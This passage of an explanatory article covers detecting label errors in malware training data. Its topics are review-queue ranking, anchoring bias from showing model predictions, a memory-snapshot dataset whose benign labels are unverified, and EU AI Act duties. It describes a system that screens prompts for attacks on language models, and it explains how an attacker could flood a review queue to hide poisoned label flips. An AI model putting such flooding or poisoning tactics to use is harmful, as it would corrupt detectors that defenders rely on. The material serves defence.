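One annotator after another labels the top-ranked image until one class has more votes than any other. The remaining images are then ranked again, and this repeats until the budget runs out. The procedure was tested in a simulation that drew new labels at random to imitate real annotators, using about 51 human answers per image for the photographs. Using a basic network, it reached 90% correct labels with a third as many new annotations as random order on the X-rays and 40% as many on the photographs. The reported reduction was as much as fourfold.

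These savings cover the easiest part of the job. At the start, 12.7% of the X-ray labels were wrong, so reaching 90% correct meant fixing only about a fifth of the errors. The method can also miss consistent errors that the model has learned, and the simulation did not test it against anyone trying to hide a wrong label.

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the evaluation data first. In one test, where 40% of the evaluation labels were wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5%, while a model with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored only 45.9%. After annotators rechecked the top fifth of the images, the better model led by 55.9% to 55.3%.

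Ranking flags by expected harm means multiplying the chance of an error by the damage it would do. A system deployed at Cisco, described in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025), uses a version of this idea. It screens prompts for attacks on language models, and people label some of the prompts. The system samples detections and near-misses for review in proportion to their risk, novelty and potential effect on customers. It also gives priority to prompts with low or borderline confidence scores.

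Including near-misses lets people sometimes see attacks the detector let through. Sampling also makes it harder for an attacker to predict which prompts someone will check, an advantage over a strict ranking. Swanda and colleagues use the human labels to detect when automatic labelling starts to drift and to determine whether a false alarm came from the detector or from a badly defined label. They don't report how much review time the system saves, so their work gives no evidence that this order is better than another.

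Novelty deserves some weight because a model is often least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and a verdict on one new file may apply to hundreds of similar ones. But most unusual files are probably harmless, and an attacker can produce odd files with little effort.

Grouping flags by contributor helps the security analyst most. In the earlier example, one account drew 89 of the 2,259 flags. Those files would be spread through a queue sorted by score, making up about one in 25, and a reviewer might never notice that they came from the same account. But *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that annotators are more likely to choose labels they have used recently, so a long run of mislabelled files from one contributor could influence an expert's verdict on the next file. A team can avoid this by giving experts the files in mixed order and grouping their verdicts by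 contributor afterwards.

### Should reviewers see the model's answer?

People often rely on a model's predictions even when they have other evidence. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company's dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions, and heat maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the company should sell the model.

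When the model had learned from mislabelled data, the testers correctly rejected it, with median ratings of 1 or 2 depending on the type of heat map. However, they relied overwhelmingly on the predictions rather than the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the heat map for a training image looked much the same whether the model had learned the image with the right or wrong label. Heat maps like these are therefore poor evidence to attach to a flag.

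The testers in that study could see the dogs and notice the mistakes, so it doesn't show that predictions lead people to the wrong answer. Newer experiments test the effect on labels more directly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people marked which themes appeared in quotations from community discussions. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, and they adopted these often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. Language models also scored significantly higher when graded against the resulting labels than against labels made without help.

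The suggestions didn't save time either. On the main dataset, people averaged 66–91 seconds per quotation with suggestions and 54 without, though some of the extra time may have gone to answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. People also felt more confident with suggestions. The themes were subjective, and annotators agreed only moderately even without suggestions, so suggestions may have less effect where the evidence is clearer.

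Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, compared labels that people gave with and without a proposed class. People clearly favoured the proposed class for kitchen objects in one dataset, but this bias was weak or absent for street scenes in another. Where the bias occurred, a statistical correction reduced it by up to about half. In a security queue, this suggests that showing analysts the model's answer would do most harm on the borderline cases where an independent opinion is most valuable.

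Language models used as reviewers have the same problem. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed these models a wrong earlier label along with the item to judge. The label blocked 48% of the corrections the models would otherwise have made and changed 10% of their correct judgements to match it. Telling the models to ignore the earlier label did not reduce the total effect, so leaving the label out of the prompt is safer.

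Some information from a model does help. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, a 2026 study, had 120 participants check boxes that a model had drawn around objects in driving images. Showing them where the model was unsure of a box's edges improved the labels and saved time. This kind of cue shows people where to look without giving them an answer. For a suspicious file, the equivalent might be to highlight an unusual section of code without giving the model's verdict.

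### Blind first, then open

A two-stage review gets most of the benefit of both hiding and showing the model's prediction. The reviewer first labels the file without seeing the prediction and can't change that label later. The reviewer then sees the prediction and can add a revised label.

The given label has to be hidden along with the model's prediction, at least when there are only two classes. A reviewer who knows that a file is in the queue because of a conflict, and that its label is "benign", can infer that the model predicted "malicious". Mixing in some unflagged files makes the prediction harder to guess.

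*RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, used this procedure to check its automatic labels. Three annotators judged 100 runs before seeing the automatic verdicts. The majority counted 89 runs as solved, and the automatic judge counted 69. Of the 24 disagreements, 22 were runs that only the annotators counted as solved, which suggested that the judge applied a stricter standard. If the annotators had seen its verdicts first, they might have adopted that standard and hidden the difference.

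The open stage matters because people overlook clues. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies speakers from what they write, annotators saw a language model's answers only after making their own first judgement. The model had identified several cases that they missed, such as a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian.

Blind review takes more time. At five minutes a file, one reviewer would need about 188 hours for the 2,259 flags, and two independent reviewers would need 377. If they differ on 20% of the files, a third opinion on those would add another 38. A team that doesn't have that much time could save the second reviewer for files where a mistake would do serious harm, and for every proposed change of label. A reviewer who changes their mind in the open stage should have to point to something in the file, because the model's confidence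 is not independent evidence.

### When the rules contradict every benign label

*When "Benign" Is Unverified* (Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when nearly everything reaches the analysts' queue. The goal was to build a system that detects malware in snapshots of a Windows computer's memory. A snapshot records what was running at the time, including processes, loaded program files and network connections.

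They used MalVol-25, a public dataset that three of them had helped create. It contains snapshots from virtual machines before and after infection. The "benign" label came from the folder that held the snapshot. The dataset's description says people inspected the clean snapshots by hand, but it records no independent check that the machines were free of suspicious activity.

The first part of the system was a set of fixed rules that gave each process points for signs such as code injected into its memory or connections like those malware uses to contact its controller. The highest score set the snapshot's risk level as low, medium, high or critical.

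The rules produced reasons to doubt the "benign" label on every control, 15 of 15 in one version of the dataset and 18 of 18 in a larger one. At least 11 of the 15 controls had a high or critical rating. On average, the controls had slightly more injected regions than the infected snapshots (11.7 vs. 10.9) and more suspicious connections (13.2 vs. 11.3). The control for the WannaCry ransomware had nine injected regions, compared with seven in its infected partner.

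Chudasama and colleagues did not conclude that the controls were infected. They give three possible explanations:

- The rules may react to legitimate behaviour, since security software also injects code into other programs.
- The machines may really have been compromised before anyone took the "clean" snapshot.
- Copying memory while a computer is running can produce inconsistent data that looks suspicious.

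The rules' error rates are unknown. If a security product triggered them on every healthy machine, they would contradict every correct "benign" label. The result therefore shows only that the labels are unverified, not that they are wrong.

Analysts can test each explanation. Pausing a virtual machine before copying its memory removes the inconsistencies that come from copying a running system. Analysts can also trace each suspicious region to the program that owns it and compare that program with known good copies, though malware can alter a trusted program after it loads. To test whether the original machine was infected, they can rebuild it from trusted installation files and take another snapshot.

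### Why almost every snapshot went to an analyst

The rest of the system combined the rules with learned models. One model estimated the probability of malware. Two others measured how closely a snapshot resembled the malware examples and the benign examples, and their difference gave a second score. The combined score was

*s* = 0.35 × classifier probability + 0.40 × resemblance score + 0.25 × rule risk

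A score below 0.40 meant "likely benign", a score of 0.65 or above meant "likely malicious", and snapshots with scores in between went to an analyst. Several checks, called gates, could also send a snapshot to an analyst if the models were uncertain or disagreed.

| Gate setting | Snapshots sent to analysts | Clear verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All gates off | 41 of 43 (95.3%) | 0 |
| Normal | 42 of 43 (97.7%) | 0 |
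| Strictest | 43 of 43 (100%) | 0 |

The snapshots that did not go to an analyst were marked "anomalous unknown", so the system never reached a clear verdict. For 41 of the 43 snapshots, the combined score fell between 0.40 and 0.65 before any gate acted (first row of the table), so cautious gates don't explain most of the unclear results.

This happened because the two resemblance models gave almost the same scores. The median scores were 0.636 and 0.646, and the scores differed by less than 0.05 on 30 snapshots. The benign model was trained on controls that looked much like the infected machines, so the difference between the scores was not very informative. If the classifier and the resemblance score are both at a neutral 0.5, even the highest possible rule risk gives a combined score of only 0.625, and the snapshot still goes to an analyst.

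When used alone, the classifier gave clear verdicts on 41 snapshots, but only 22 of them (54%) matched the labels. Chudasama and colleagues calculate that if 1% of computers were infected, the classifier would raise about 70 false alarms for each real infection. All these figures are rough because they come from 43 snapshots in one dataset, and they are weak evidence of how such systems would work with verified labels.

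A team can hide this workload by reporting only accuracy and leaving out the cases it passed to people. Chudasama and colleagues therefore want developers to report the share of cases sent to analysts, the share that get a clear verdict, the results with the gates off, and the expected precision at a realistic infection rate. Developers should also count every example that someone has to open, which Krauß and colleagues did not do for LabelTrust.

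A short queue can be just as misleading. On CIC-MalMem-2022, a larger dataset of 58,596 memory records, models reached about 99.9% accuracy and sent only 0.09% of cases to review with the gates off. But every benign record contained at least one injected region, and the average number of shared code libraries per process alone separated the classes almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). The models had probably learned that the benign records came from busier computers. A workload figure is therefore informative only if someone has checked the labels.

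For each snapshot, the system records whether the rules dispute the label, why, and whether the snapshot may enter strict training. None of the controls qualified for strict training. Chudasama and colleagues propose adding a separate field for the verified state (clean, compromised, disputed or unverified), with the reviewer, date and decision. It could be filled in only after an independent check. The separate field would keep later users of the data from reading "disputed by the rules" as "infected".

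### Checking the reviewers and the check

A team can estimate how many errors the check misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged files. In the invented collection, 820 of the 97,741 unflagged files have wrong labels. A sample of 500 would contain about four of them, which suggests a total of roughly 780. But four errors in 500 are compatible with any total from about 200 to 2,000, so the check's recall could be anywhere from 39% to 86%. The sample would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of the 20 missed label flips.

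Random checks can find errors even in careful labelling. Penquitt and colleagues commissioned 5,000 hours of work to relabel four image datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Experts then examined 500 or 600 images from each dataset and found that the new labels still missed 4–12% of the visible objects, compared with 11–42% for the original labels.

Small labelling error rates matter a lot for security tools. Swanda and colleagues point out that the error rate of benign labels must not exceed the false-alarm rate a detector has to meet. If 1% of the prompts labelled benign are attacks, a perfect detector appears to have a false-alarm rate of 1%, and nobody can use those labels to show that it meets a target of 0.1%.

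A team can also measure a reviewer's mistakes by mixing in files whose correct labels it already knows. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this with a single annotator, who never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The following formula corrects for both kinds of mistake:

true share wrong = (observed share − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

Here *f* is the share of correct labels that the reviewer calls wrong, and *m* is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer accepts. If this annotator judged 10% of labels wrong, the corrected figure would be 0.10/0.71, or about 14%.

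Agreement between reviewers is a useful check only if they worked independently. Reviewers who have seen the model's prediction may agree because of it, so the team should calculate agreement from the blind stage. Low agreement often means that the label definitions need revision.

### Flooding the queue

An attacker can overwhelm analysts by submitting many mislabeled samples. Suppose analysts can check 400 flags a week, and someone submits 5,000 ordinary programs labeled "malicious". The model confidently disagrees with all of these labels, so the programs go to the top of a queue sorted by label quality and occupy the analysts for more than 12 weeks. During that time, a smaller set of carefully chosen label flips can remain unreviewed lower in the queue.

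If the system adds unreviewed files to training after a deadline, the attacker only has to wait. If it holds them indefinitely, the attacker can keep good data out of training by provoking label conflicts. Neither default is safe in every case, but releasing unreviewed files seems worse when a single backdoor could do great harm.

Several measures make flooding harder:

- The team can limit how many places in the queue one account may take. With a limit of 20 a week, one account could fill only 5% of the analysts' time, although 20 accounts could still fill all of it.
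- Reviewers can treat near-identical files as one case. If a random 50 of the 5,000 programs all have wrong labels, the team can be fairly confident that at least 94% of the batch does too, and can reject those labels together.
- Part of the weekly budget can go to randomly chosen flags, so that no attacker can push every other file out of reach.
- A sudden rise in flags can trigger an investigation of the source, though a faulty labelling rule or a new model version could also cause one.

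### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, to address both label errors and tampering. Article 10 covers how providers manage training, validation and test data, including how they label and clean them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose.

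Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data, as well as inputs designed to make a model err. For systems that keep learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

Neither article requires label-conflict detection or sets an acceptable error rate. Review records could help a provider show how it looked for errors, but a label check alone would be weak evidence of compliance with Article 15, because some poisoned examples have correct labels.

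These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed both dates, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to the products. Many malware detectors will probably fall outside both groups, since the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure.
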